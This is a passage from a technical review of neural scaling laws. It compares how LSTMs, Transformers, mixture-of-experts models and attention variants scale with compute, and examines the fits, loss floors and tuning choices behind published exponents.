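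Leaving the floor out of the fit can also hide a difference in exponents, because it flattens the better network's line more. Suppose half the loss of the SGD-trained character model were irreducible. Adam's loss was 5% lower, so its reducible loss would need an exponent about 6% higher for the two lines to look parallel. Nobody knows what the floor was in that experiment, and including one in the fit can leave the exponent uncertain. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) fitted power laws with a floor to the learning curve of an image-recognition Transformer, and exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 matched it almost equally well. The best fit was 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for longer training.

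The networks in each comparison were also similar. Both word-prediction architectures were recurrent, both speech models contained recurrent layers, and all three translation designs kept at least half of a Transformer. Bansal and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not expect their finding to hold in every case, and that very different architectures might behave differently. Later papers that cite the constant-only view as a general rule tend to omit this qualification.

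Wider comparisons have since given mixed results. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures, including Transformers, mixtures of experts and convolutional networks, and found that the best one changed with scale. That change could come from different exponents or from uneven tuning, but not from a shift in the constant alone. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly identical exponents for a modern Transformer and one with several of its components reverted to older designs, which agrees with the early studies. However, Kaplan and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues both found that purely recurrent networks and Transformers differed by more than a constant, a comparison the early studies never made in full.

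## LSTMs against Transformers

Three studies that compared LSTMs with complete Transformers suggest that switching between them changes more than the constant. Two of the studies measured exponents, and only one of those used text.

### Loss by position in the text

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared them at equal numbers of non-embedding parameters. They also recorded the loss at each position in the context. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on tokens near the beginning of the context but worse on later ones.

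To predict the fifth token, a model can use only the four before it, and either architecture can handle that. The 900th token has 899 before it. Kaplan and colleagues found that a fixed-size Transformer's loss falls roughly as a power of the token's position, so additional context keeps helping.

An LSTM has to compress all earlier text into a fixed number of stored values. At each new token, the forget gate multiplies every stored value by a factor between 0 and 1, and the network then adds new information. A common starting setting for the gate gives a factor of about 0.73, which leaves about 4% of a value after ten tokens. Training can push the factor towards 1, but while the network preserves a value for hundreds of tokens, it can't use that place to store anything else. To learn that a token 500 positions back is useful, the network also has to pass an error signal back through 500 steps,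 and the signal usually fades on the way.

Attention connects any two positions in a single step, however far apart they are, and the information available to it grows with the text. This suggests why the Transformer's advantage might grow with scale. Kaplan and colleagues observed that, during training, a Transformer learns short-range patterns before long-range ones. Once a model predicts well from nearby tokens, further improvement depends more on distant ones, which an LSTM uses poorly.

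Their comparison is only indirect evidence about the compute exponent, because they plotted LSTM performance against parameters rather than compute and gave no exponent for the LSTMs. The choice of axis can change which architecture looks better. Recurrent Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, did slightly better than ordinary ones at equal parameter counts and slightly worse at equal compute. The LSTMs' ranking is less likely to change, since an LSTM uses each non-embedding parameter about once per token, as a Transformer does.

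### Slopes measured on speech

Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, measured the slope of loss against compute for LSTMs and Transformers trained on 23,000 hours of English voice commands. Each second of audio was represented as 100 frames of 64 numbers. The networks predicted ten consecutive frames, and the loss was based on the absolute difference between predicted and actual values. Because this loss is not measured in nats, the exponents are not comparable with those for text.

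The middle of the network was a stack of either LSTM layers or Transformer layers. In preliminary tests, LSTMs did best when their width was 256 times the number of layers, and Transformers when it was 64 times, so larger models of both kinds were wider and deeper. Droppo and Elibol then fitted a power law with a shared floor of 0.306 to the best losses at each amount of compute. The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the Transformers, so halving the reducible loss takes about 64 times the compute with an LSTM and 34 times with a Transformer. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the Transformer's compute multiplier grows by about half with every tenfold increase in compute.

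The exponents depend heavily on the loss floor. By the formula that Droppo and Elibol fitted to their fully trained models, even a two-layer Transformer has a loss of about 0.34, only about a tenth of which is above the floor of 0.306. Their fits to model size and data used a floor of 0.316 instead. At a loss of 0.34, using the higher floor would make the slope about one and a half times as steep. The change would affect both architectures, so the Transformer might still have the steeper curve, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Droppo and Elibol also describe a single learning-rate schedule for all their models, with no separate tuning for each architecture.

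### A direct comparison on text

Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and Transformers on text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Much of the commentary on their paper concerns past progress, because MIT FutureTech, which produced the paper, attributes most historical efficiency gains to improvements that grow with scale. That conclusion rests on the exponents they measured in a set of small experiments that took about three days on eight graphics processors.

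The study trained three kinds of network. The modern Transformer has today's standard components. The "Retro" Transformer is the same model with four choices reversed to approximate the 2017 design. The third is a single-layer LSTM without later refinements, and its settings are based on a strong recipe from 2017.

The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and grew deeper in proportion to their width, from 2 layers to 16. The LSTMs grew only in width. The paper's appendix lists them at 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, a range chosen to cover similar amounts of compute, but the main text gives an upper limit of 11.2 million. All the networks used the same tokenizer and sequences of 128 tokens.

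Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. At each of 11 widths, they tried eight learning rates in short runs that used 5% of the compute-optimal number of tokens. They fitted a parabola to the losses to estimate the best rate at that width, then fitted a power law relating the best rate to model size. They used this power law to set the learning rate for every full run.

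Gundlach and colleagues used 40 tokens per parameter in the full runs, twice the usual optimum, so that every training curve would reach the compute-optimal frontier. This frontier is the lowest loss any model achieved at each amount of compute. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from all the losses and fitted a power law to the frontier points from 10^16 FLOP upwards.

| Architecture | Constant | γ | Extra compute to halve reducible loss |
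|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| One-layer LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 31,000 times |

The LSTM's exponent is 0.022 lower than the Retro Transformer's and 0.026 lower than the modern Transformer's. Most of the change in exponent therefore came with the Transformer itself, not with later refinements. The experiment does not show which part of the Transformer is responsible. Attention is not the only difference between the two sets of models, because the Transformers gained layers as they grew and the LSTMs did not.

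### The multiplier from the fitted curves

For the modern Transformer and the LSTM, the fitted curves are

L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The Transformer does better above roughly 10^13 FLOP, which is where the two curves cross when extended to lower compute. The LSTM has the smaller constant, but the constant is the height of the curve at 1 FLOP, far below any real experiment, so a smaller one doesn't make the LSTM the better architecture.

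Setting the two reducible losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives the multiplier. For a Transformer trained with compute C, it is about

9.4 × 10^(−6) · C^0.388

The power 0.388 is 0.093/0.067 − 1, so the multiplier grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Transformer compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats) | LSTM compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
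| 10^16 | 4.70 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 3.73 | 9.1 × 10^19 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 3.09 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 2.68 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3,250 |

Only the first row is near the measurements. The largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND count, and the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10^17. The figure of 3,250 assumes that the LSTM's line stays straight for another eight and a half orders of magnitude. The multiplier implied by the curves grows from about 7 to about 14 within the range of the LSTM runs used in the fit.

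Commentary from early 2026 quotes an older version of the paper. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, gives multipliers of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16, and a total efficiency gain of over 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP. The current curves give 6.2, 23 and about 7,900, but the last comparison is inexact because the older total also includes an estimated gain from mixtures of experts. Some of the older figures remain in the main text of the current version.

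### Components and optimizers

Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer one at a time to find out how much each contributes. They measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that every variant could reach.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each sub-layer | Normalization after it | 1.87 |
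| AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Linear or inverse-square-root schedule | under 1.05 |

(Normalization rescales the values passing between parts of the network, RMSNorm is a simpler way of doing it, and an activation is the nonlinear function inside a feed-forward network.)

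Multiplying the separate gains overestimates the total. For the four choices reversed in the Retro Transformer, the product is 3.55, but the actual difference, based on the fitted curves, is 1.33. For the full step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7, but the measured gain is 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best with others of the same generation, so replacing one part of a modern Transformer with an older part can do more damage than replacing all of them together.

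The size of the discrepancy depends on how one measures the combined gain. Individual training runs, rather than the fitted curves, give 2.7 for the four choices, which is much closer to the product of 3.55. They give 5.9 for the full step, which is still far below 21.7. Separate gains therefore still shouldn't be multiplied, but the four Transformer components may interact less than the fitted curves suggest.

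None of these components seems to change the slope much. On the published curves, the modern Transformer's multiplier over the Retro version rises from about 1.1 at 10^16 FLOP to 2.0 at 10^22, because their exponents differ by 0.004. That difference exceeds the fits' statistical error, but a tuning error could easily produce it. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run a separate ladder for each component, so a small increase in slope from one could have offset a decrease from another.

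They ran a full ladder with SGD, using no weight decay and high momentum, which averages each update with earlier ones. The line was nearly parallel to AdamW's, as in the character-prediction experiment of Hestness and colleagues. This is reasonable evidence that the choice between SGD and AdamW mainly affects the constant. But SGD was unstable, and they found it nearly impossible to scale the Transformer with it at batch sizes above 128. Even the constant may depend on such settings, since they cite another study in which well-chosen hyperparameters left only a very small gap between SGD and Adam. Researchers had long considered SGD inherently worse for Transformers, and the LSTM may likewise have better settings that nobody has found.

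### A slope measured over a narrow range

The fit starts at 10^16 FLOP and the largest LSTM run used about 10^17, so the LSTM's slope comes from roughly a tenfold range of compute. Over that range, a difference of 0.026 in the exponent changes the ratio between the two reducible losses by only 6%. The LSTM's fitted loss at 10^17 FLOP is 4.78 nats. If the LSTM had started from the same loss at 10^16 FLOP and followed the Transformer's slope, it would have reached 4.61.

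A gap of 0.17 nats is well above the variation between random seeds, which Kaplan and colleagues estimated at about 0.02, but tuning can change the loss by more. When Gundlach and colleagues switched off dropout in an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters, its loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They had inherited dropout from a recipe designed for much smaller datasets. If another inherited setting suits small LSTMs better than large ones, it could account for part of the difference in slope.

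Small changes in the exponent have a very large effect on the extrapolation. If the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP stays as measured, but its exponent changes so that the gap between the architectures shrinks or grows by a quarter, the multiplier at 10^22 FLOP falls to about 470 or rises to about 34,000. Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar test on their estimate of total progress and got a similarly wide range. Epoch AI makes the same objection to the older version, calling the extrapolation heroic, and adds that the effect of scale might itself change with scale. Gundlach told Epoch AI that the project had little compute available.

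The Transformer's exponent lies within the range that Porian and colleagues found with much larger models, but the LSTM's has no comparable check. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and point out that researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers well. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* rates their evidence for the importance of scale-dependent improvements as good, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* repeats their finding that the gap grows with scale. Both rely on the study by Gundlach and colleagues, so neither adds independent measurements.

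### One layer and a short context

Restricting the LSTMs to one layer was sensible at the sizes tested. Gundlach and colleagues also trained two-layer LSTMs at a range of sizes, and these had higher losses at every size and a lower exponent. Droppo and Elibol's rule also gives one layer for a width of 256.

At larger scales the same rule calls for more layers. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that corresponds to a model with about 520 billion parameters. A single layer with that many parameters would be about 255,000 units wide, whereas the rule from Droppo and Elibol would give about 100 layers, each about 25,000 units wide. Their LSTMs also had layer normalization and shortcuts around most layers, both of which make deep networks easier to train. In their study, the Transformer's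 exponent was 18% higher than the LSTM's, compared with 39% for text. The design of their LSTMs could explain the smaller difference, but so could the change of task.

The 128-token context limited both architectures. Kaplan and colleagues found the Transformer's advantage in the later part of a 1,024-token context. Sequences of 128 tokens leave out most of that part, so a longer context might have widened the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also truncated the LSTM's error signal after 32 steps. The LSTM's memory can carry information further than that, but training doesn't directly teach it to do so. The Transformer had no such restriction within its 128 tokens, so some of the LSTM's disadvantage may come from this training choice rather than from the architecture.

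### The cost of the vocabulary

In networks this small, much of the compute goes to scoring the vocabulary in the output layer. Gundlach and colleagues used one table for both the input embeddings and the output layer. Based on the published widths, this table holds about 98% of the smallest Transformer's parameters and about 44% of the largest one's. In the LSTMs, its share falls only from over 99% at a width of 32 to 94% at a width of 384.

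As the Transformers grow, a rapidly increasing share of their compute goes to the layers that process the context, while nearly all of the LSTMs' compute still goes to scoring the vocabulary. An LSTM with one layer would have to be about 6,300 units wide before its recurrent layer used half the compute. This could make the Transformer's curve steeper in small experiments and have less effect in large ones. The agreement with Porian's exponents suggests that this difference hasn't inflated the Transformer's slope much, but the LSTM's slope might still rise at larger sizes.

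### A lower exponent or a higher floor

The LSTM's limited use of distant text could also raise its loss floor. If an architecture can use only the last few dozen tokens, its best possible loss is the uncertainty about the next token given those tokens, which is greater than the uncertainty given all the preceding text. Subtracting the Transformer's lower floor from the LSTM's loss would then make the LSTM's slope appear too shallow.

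Gundlach and colleagues assume that the floor is a property of the dataset and the same for every model. When they instead fitted it within a range of 1.3 to 2.2, the estimates for all three architectures were close to 1.9. The LSTM's estimate did not reach the upper limit, which is mild evidence against a much higher floor. Droppo and Elibol also found that a single floor fit both architectures, and took this as a hint that it is a property of the data. But speech frames are only a hundredth of a second apart, so distant context may matter less for predicting the next few frames.

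The published measurements cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict almost the same losses in the measured range. Suppose the LSTM had the Transformer's exponent of 0.093 and a floor of 2.77 nats. If this curve is matched to the fitted curve in the middle of the measured range, the two differ by less than 0.01 nats at 10^17 FLOP, about 0.06 at 10^19, and 0.17 at 10^21.

Whether the multiplier of 3,250 is too low or too high depends on which of the two explanations is right. The modern Transformer's fitted loss at 10^22 FLOP is 2.68 nats, which is below the alternative floor. If that floor is correct, an LSTM of this kind could not match the Transformer with any amount of compute, and the multiplier would be too low. If deeper and better-tuned LSTMs followed a steeper curve instead, the multiplier would be too high. Gundlach and colleagues also left out LSTM variants developed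 after 2018, so newer recurrent designs may scale differently.

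## Mixture-of-experts models against dense models

A mixture of experts keeps the Transformer's attention but replaces its feed-forward layers with larger ones, and each token uses only a small part of them. Published results differ on how its advantage over dense Transformers changes with compute. The advantage shrinks as models grow in the law from *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022), but increases in the law from *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024). Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of 2.

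### How routing works

In a dense Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many such networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. In the standard design, the layer processes a token (at this stage a list of numbers) in four steps:

1. The router multiplies the list by a matrix, which gives one score per expert, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
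2. It selects the experts with the highest weights, often just one or two.
3. Those experts process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

The selection in step 2 is all-or-nothing, so a small change in a score usually has no effect on it, and training gets no signal about which way to adjust the router. The weights in step 4 partly make up for this. A router can also send most tokens to a few experts while the rest learn little. To counter this, designers usually add a penalty for uneven use and cap the number of tokens each expert receives. Clark and colleagues set the cap at twice the average share, and surplus tokens skipped the layer.

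### Two model sizes

A mixture-of-experts model stores more parameters (its total count) than it uses to process each token (its active count). In a typical Transformer layer of width d, attention has 4d² parameters and the feed-forward network has 8d². If 64 experts of that size replace the feed-forward network and each token uses one, the layer stores 516d² parameters but uses 12d² per token, so the total count is 43 times the active count. The compute per token is about the same as for a dense layer with 12d² parameters.

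Neither compute per token nor total parameters predicts a mixture-of-experts model's loss on its own. Clark and colleagues varied how many experts each token used and how many layers had routing, and found that one law using both quantities fitted nearly all the variants.

Counting total or active parameters gives the same exponent if the ratio between them stays fixed across the series of models. For example, if every model has 43 times as many total parameters as active ones, switching between the counts replaces N with 43N in A/N^α, which changes only A. If the ratio grows with model size, however, loss falls faster as a function of active parameters than of total parameters.

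### The 2022 law and its cutoff

Clark and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained 168 models with up to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts. They compared three routing methods, including one that involves no learning and picks the expert from the token's number in the vocabulary. For each method they fitted

log L = a · log N + b · log X + c · log N · log X + d

where N is the number of active parameters, X is the number of experts and the logarithms are to base 10. (They replaced X with an adjusted count that levels off at a few hundred.) For the best method, a is −0.082, b is −0.108, c is 0.009 and d is 1.104.

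Because c, the coefficient on the product term, is positive, doubling the experts cuts the loss by a smaller percentage as N grows. If c were zero, the percentage would be the same for a model of any size. In separate fits for each size, doubling the experts lowered the loss by about 2.4% at 15 million active parameters and 1.3% at 1.3 billion. Equivalently, the exponent on model size fell from 0.078 for dense models to 0.066 with 64 experts and 0.060 with 512.

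The formula also gives the size of the dense model that would match a given mixture of experts. A 64-expert model with 15 million active parameters matches a dense model about 6 times as large. The ratio falls to 3 at 1.3 billion active parameters and to about 1.5 at 100 billion. The benefit disappears where b + c · log N equals zero. Clark and colleagues estimate that this happens at 937 billion parameters for the best routing method and about 85 billion for the other two.

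These cutoffs are sensitive to small changes in the fitted coefficients. For the method that trains its router by reinforcement learning, the rounded coefficients in the paper give a cutoff of 32 billion parameters instead of 85 billion. Clark and colleagues calculated that changing b by 0.01 would lower this cutoff to 9 billion. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this method, and it still did much better than a dense model of the same size.

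### Why the advantage seemed to shrink

All the models in the main experiment trained on 130 billion tokens, which is about 8,700 tokens per active parameter for the smallest and 100 for the largest. A model at the 937-billion-parameter cutoff would get only 0.14, while about 20 is optimal for dense models. Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers held only for this training length and expected the cutoff to rise with more data. In a small test of models with 15 million active parameters, training four times as long lowered the loss by 0.05 nats for the dense model and by 0.07 for a model with 512 experts.

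The law also sets no lower limit on loss. With a fixed amount of data, even an infinitely large model can't get below the irreducible loss plus the data penalty, about 2.0 nats for 130 billion tokens by Hoffmann's constants. If routing always had the same effect as making a dense model five times larger, the same constants would give a dense loss that fell from 3.48 nats at 15 million parameters to 2.32 at 1.3 billion, and a routed loss that fell from 2.85 to 2.19. On a log-log plot of loss against parameters, straight lines through these points fall with slopes of 0.090 and 0.060 and meet near 10 billion parameters, so a constant fivefold advantage would look as if it were about to disappear. The 2022 fit therefore can't rule out a constant advantage in the real experiment, though this calculation doesn't prove there was one.

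### Granularity and the 2024 law

Earlier designs usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward network it replaced. Krajewski and colleagues made this size adjustable through granularity, G, which is the width of the ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert. At a granularity of 4, each expert is a quarter of the usual size, there are four times as many of them, and each token goes to four. The total and active parameter counts stay the same, apart from the router, but the router can choose from many more combinations of experts.

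They also varied the training length from 16 to 130 billion tokens. In all their main runs, the experts together held 64 times as many parameters as the feed-forward network they replaced. The law they fitted to over 100 runs is

L = E + (g/G^δ + A)/P^α + B/D^β

where P is total parameters and E is the floor. The fit gave g = 2.1 and δ = 0.58, so finer experts lower the parameter penalty, with diminishing returns. Dense models follow the ordinary Chinchilla formula. The last column below combines the two exponents in each row.

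| Architecture | A | α | B | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 18.1 | 0.115 | 30.8 | 0.147 | 0.0645 |
| Dense | 16.3 | 0.126 | 26.7 | 0.127 | 0.0632 |

The mixture of experts has a lower exponent for parameters than the dense model and a higher one for data. An experiment that varies only model size, as the 2022 one did, detects only the first difference. When both data and model size grow with compute, the two differences nearly cancel, and γ is 2% higher for the mixture of experts.

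Krajewski and colleagues use this law to predict that a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this multiplier passes 40 at 10^25 FLOP. The multiplier therefore grows by about 15% with every tenfold increase in compute, while the Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows 2.4-fold. If training budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the mixture-of-experts multiplier doubles in about eight years.

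The 2% difference in γ accounts for only about a third of this growth. Most of the rest comes from finer experts, because the best granularity rises from 8 near 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 64 near 5 × 10^25. The router's share of the compute also falls over this range, from about 11% to 4%.

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the reversal of the 2022 forecast to training length. If the number of tokens is fixed, they argue, large models are so undertrained that dense ones overtake mixtures of experts. But their published coefficients don't produce this crossing at 130 billion tokens. The data penalty at that length is 0.72 nats for the mixture of experts and 1.04 for the dense model, and the mixture of experts stays ahead at every size. Training length can explain why the 2022 slopes were flatter, but the predicted crossing may be due more to the missing floor.

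### How much of the growth the experiments measured

The 2024 runs used roughly 3 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and the largest had 85 million active parameters. Even the twentyfold multiplier at 10^20 FLOP depends on the predicted loss of a dense model trained with about 100 times as much compute as any in the study. The runs were also far from compute-optimal. Every mixture of experts in the main set trained on over 300 tokens per active parameter, while the optimum under the fitted law is about 44 for a model with 100 million active parameters. The curve of compute-optimal losses is therefore extrapolated in both compute and the ratio of data to model size.

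A second set of runs suggests that the fitted exponents are too uncertain to establish a difference of 2%. When Krajewski and colleagues repeated the fit with experts holding 16 times the usual parameters instead of 64 times, they found an α of 0.124 and a β of 0.169, so γ was 0.072. The change in γ is more than five times the difference between mixtures of experts and dense models. The second set was smaller and used shorter training runs, so some of the change may be noise.

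Another problem is the floor, which Krajewski and colleagues estimated from the mixtures of experts and then reused for the dense models. Their value is 0.47 nats, while Gundlach's group assumed 1.9 for the same collection of web text. The gap is large, though differences in vocabulary make the two numbers hard to compare exactly. A floor that is too low flattens the better architecture's slope more, so this error would tend to hide a growing advantage rather than create one. It still makes the predicted losses at 10^25 FLOP hard to trust.

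Every run also used the same peak learning rate, 0.0002. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group, found that the best rate falls as models grow and as the number of experts increases. If that rule applies to the earlier experiments, 0.0002 is about an eighth of the best rate for a dense model with 85 million parameters and a third of that for its 64-expert counterpart. The dense models may therefore have been at a disadvantage, which would inflate the multiplier.

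### The laws from 2025

Ludziejewski and colleagues fixed several of these problems. They trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, and set the learning rate by a rule that accounts for both model size and the number of experts. They fitted dense models and mixtures of experts together:

L = E + A(X)/N^α(X) + B(X)/D^β(X)

Here N is the number of active parameters. The constants and exponents all depend on the number of experts, X, but the floor is the same for every X. Each exponent changes in proportion to the logarithm of an adjusted expert count, much like the one in the 2022 law. The law predicted the 30 best runs, which were left out of the fit, with a typical error of 0.004 nats and a maximum of 0.018.

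Their compute-optimal models show the same shift in exponents as the 2024 fit.

| Compute (FLOP) | Dense: parameters, tokens | 32 experts: active parameters, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.7 billion, 9.7 billion | 0.67 billion, 24.9 billion |
| 10^22 | 18.8 billion, 88.6 billion | 12.2 billion, 136.9 billion |

The best model size grows as about C^0.52 for dense models and C^0.63 for models with 32 experts. This exponent equals β/(α+β), so β must be about 1.1 times α in the dense models and 1.7 times α with 32 experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues report that the compute savings from switching to a mixture of experts increase with the number of experts and, when that number is fixed, with the budget. The experts are full-sized, so this growth doesn't depend on granularity. This is better evidence for a growing multiplier than the 2024 result, although the law assumes a shared floor and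 exponents that vary with the number of experts.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits the multiplier directly, using over 300 models. In the fit, the multiplier is a power law in total compute and the share of parameters that are active, so it grows with compute instead of staying constant. As a test, the researchers trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters and found an advantage of over 7 times, as the law had predicted. This result confirms the size of the multiplier at one scale but supports the fitted growth only indirectly.

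*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) proposes a law in which the exponents for model size and data don't depend on how many experts there are or how many each token uses. The law was fitted to 446 mixture-of-experts models with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters, trained on 10 to 50 billion tokens, and checked on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It contains a term proportional to the active share of the parameters. If that share stays fixed, the term doesn't shrink as the model grows, so it effectively raises the loss floor. The best active share therefore falls with size, from 43% at 20 billion total parameters to 20% at 1 trillion. When Zhao and colleagues also consider efficiency, they recommend 5% to 9%. A developer following this law would make models sparser as they grew, and an observer could mistake the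 effect for a better exponent. The figure for 1 trillion parameters is extrapolated from models less than a hundredth of that size.

### Constant or growing

Chen and colleagues list mixtures of experts among the architectures that improve the exponent, citing the extrapolated 2024 law. They also mention a looped mixture of experts, which reuses its layers, with gains that grow with scale on proprietary data. Gundlach and colleagues use a single factor of 2 from a survey of earlier literature. They didn't train any mixtures of experts, and they note that the effects of newer recipes that scale up the number of experts may depend on scale. The two papers therefore don't report conflicting measurements.

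The two positions differ by about a factor of ten at 10^20 FLOP, which is much more than the predicted growth. They differ partly because the factor of 20 is for 64-fold expansion with the best granularity and training length, whereas the factor of 2 is meant to summarize published gains up to 2023. The multiplier also depends on the text used for testing. Clark and colleagues found that a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched dense models with 370 million parameters on their validation text, 284 million on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 535 million on another text collection.

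Whether the multiplier grows also depends on what stays fixed as compute increases. The 2022 experiment fixed the training length and the size of each expert relative to the model. The 2024 law fixes the ratio of total to active parameters, but the experts get finer, so their number rises from 512 to 4,096 over the range of predictions.

Adding experts as compute grows can produce a growing multiplier even if no fixed design has a better exponent. Suppose each doubling of the number of experts makes the multiplier 1.3 times as large at any level of compute. A developer who doubles the number of experts with every tenfold increase in compute then gets a multiplier that grows 1.3-fold each time, which has the same effect as raising γ from 0.100 to 0.111. The curve is steeper because the number of experts keeps rising, so it flattens when more experts stop helping or no longer fit in memory.

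Memory limits can reverse the trend. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts (one expert means a dense model) for a model that must fit in the memory of particular hardware, counting the memory needed to process 16,000 tokens of context.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
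| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

On fixed hardware, the best number of experts falls as the compute budget grows, because extra compute is eventually better used to apply every stored parameter to every token. For 16 experts to remain the best choice as compute grows from 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, memory has to grow from 24 to 640 GB. Memory then grows roughly as the square root of compute, as does the best size of a dense model.

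## Replacing the attention operation

Some designs replace attention with a richer operation that takes more compute. One example is 2-simplicial attention, whose developers claim a higher exponent for model size. Other designs use an operation that takes less compute, growing only in proportion to the length of the text. These seem to change mainly the constant.

### Ten architectures, one recipe

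Tay and colleagues trained over 100 models, most of them encoder-decoders, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained each model on C4 for 524,288 steps with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, then fitted a straight line to each architecture's results. The Transformer's published slope of 0.54 matches a loss that falls by 0.54 nats with every tenfold increase in compute per forward pass, so it is not an exponent. A power law without a floor, fitted to the same losses, has an exponent of 0.12.

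The last column below gives the slope of a line through the losses that the paper lists in its main results.

| Architecture | Difference from the Transformer | Loss, smallest to largest model | Published slope | Slope of listed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | reuses the same layers | 2.73 to 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Funnel Transformer | shortens the sequence inside the encoder | 2.58 to 1.61 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
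| Transformer | none | 2.47 to 1.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Gated linear units | different feed-forward network | 2.35 to 1.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Evolved Transformer | adds convolutions, found by automated search | 2.45 to 1.55 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Performer | approximates attention in linear time | 2.88 to 2.16 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| MLP-Mixer | fixed mixing of positions in the encoder | 2.15 to 1.61 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
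| Lightweight convolutions | combine only nearby positions | 2.50 to 1.75 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Switch Transformer | mixture of experts | 2.01 to 1.62 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Tay and colleagues conclude that the ordinary Transformer scales best, but the listed losses don't support this, since two architectures have steeper slopes than it does. The published fits may include variants that the main results leave out, but the slopes are also sensitive to single models. The largest Switch model did worse than the next largest, which Tay and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of scaling method. Without that model, the Switch slope is 0.50.

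The slope also depends on the smallest model included, because loss falls fastest among the smallest models. The main results include no tiny version of the MLP-Mixer, so its line starts at the second size. If the Transformer's line starts there too, its slope drops to 0.41, below the Mixer's 0.46.

The reversals in ranking depend less on the fits. The Evolved Transformer has a slightly lower loss than the Transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49), where it also uses 12% more compute. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scores 66.2 against the Transformer's 65.3 at the second size, and 78.3 against 81.5 at the largest. The loss of lightweight convolutions is 0.03 nats higher than the Transformer's at the smallest size and 0.26 nats higher at the largest.

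Uneven tuning could still explain these differences in slope, because the shared recipe follows T5, a Transformer, and may suit the other designs less well as they grow. The slopes also reflect α more than γ, since every model trained for the same number of steps. The convolutions and the Performer seem to have a worse slope with model size, while gated linear units mainly improve the constant, and only at the smaller sizes.

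### Scores for triples of tokens

In ordinary attention, the network computes three lists of d numbers for each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score that position i gives to an earlier position j is

s(i,j) = (1/√d) · Σ q_i · k_j

where the sum runs over the d entries of the two lists. The network turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for position i is the weighted average of the values. Each score therefore concerns a pair of tokens.

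2-simplicial attention, the subject of *Fast and Simplex*, scores triples. Each position gets a second key k′ and a second value v′, and the score is

s(i,j,k) = (1/√d) · Σ q_i · k_j · k′_k

The weights now cover all pairs of positions j and k, and each pair contributes the entry-by-entry product of v_j and v′_k. This helps with tasks that depend on three tokens together. One such task is to decide, for each number in a sequence, whether two others bring the sum to zero in modular arithmetic. The paper proves that a single unit of triple attention can do this, although the proof uses a more elaborate score than the one above.

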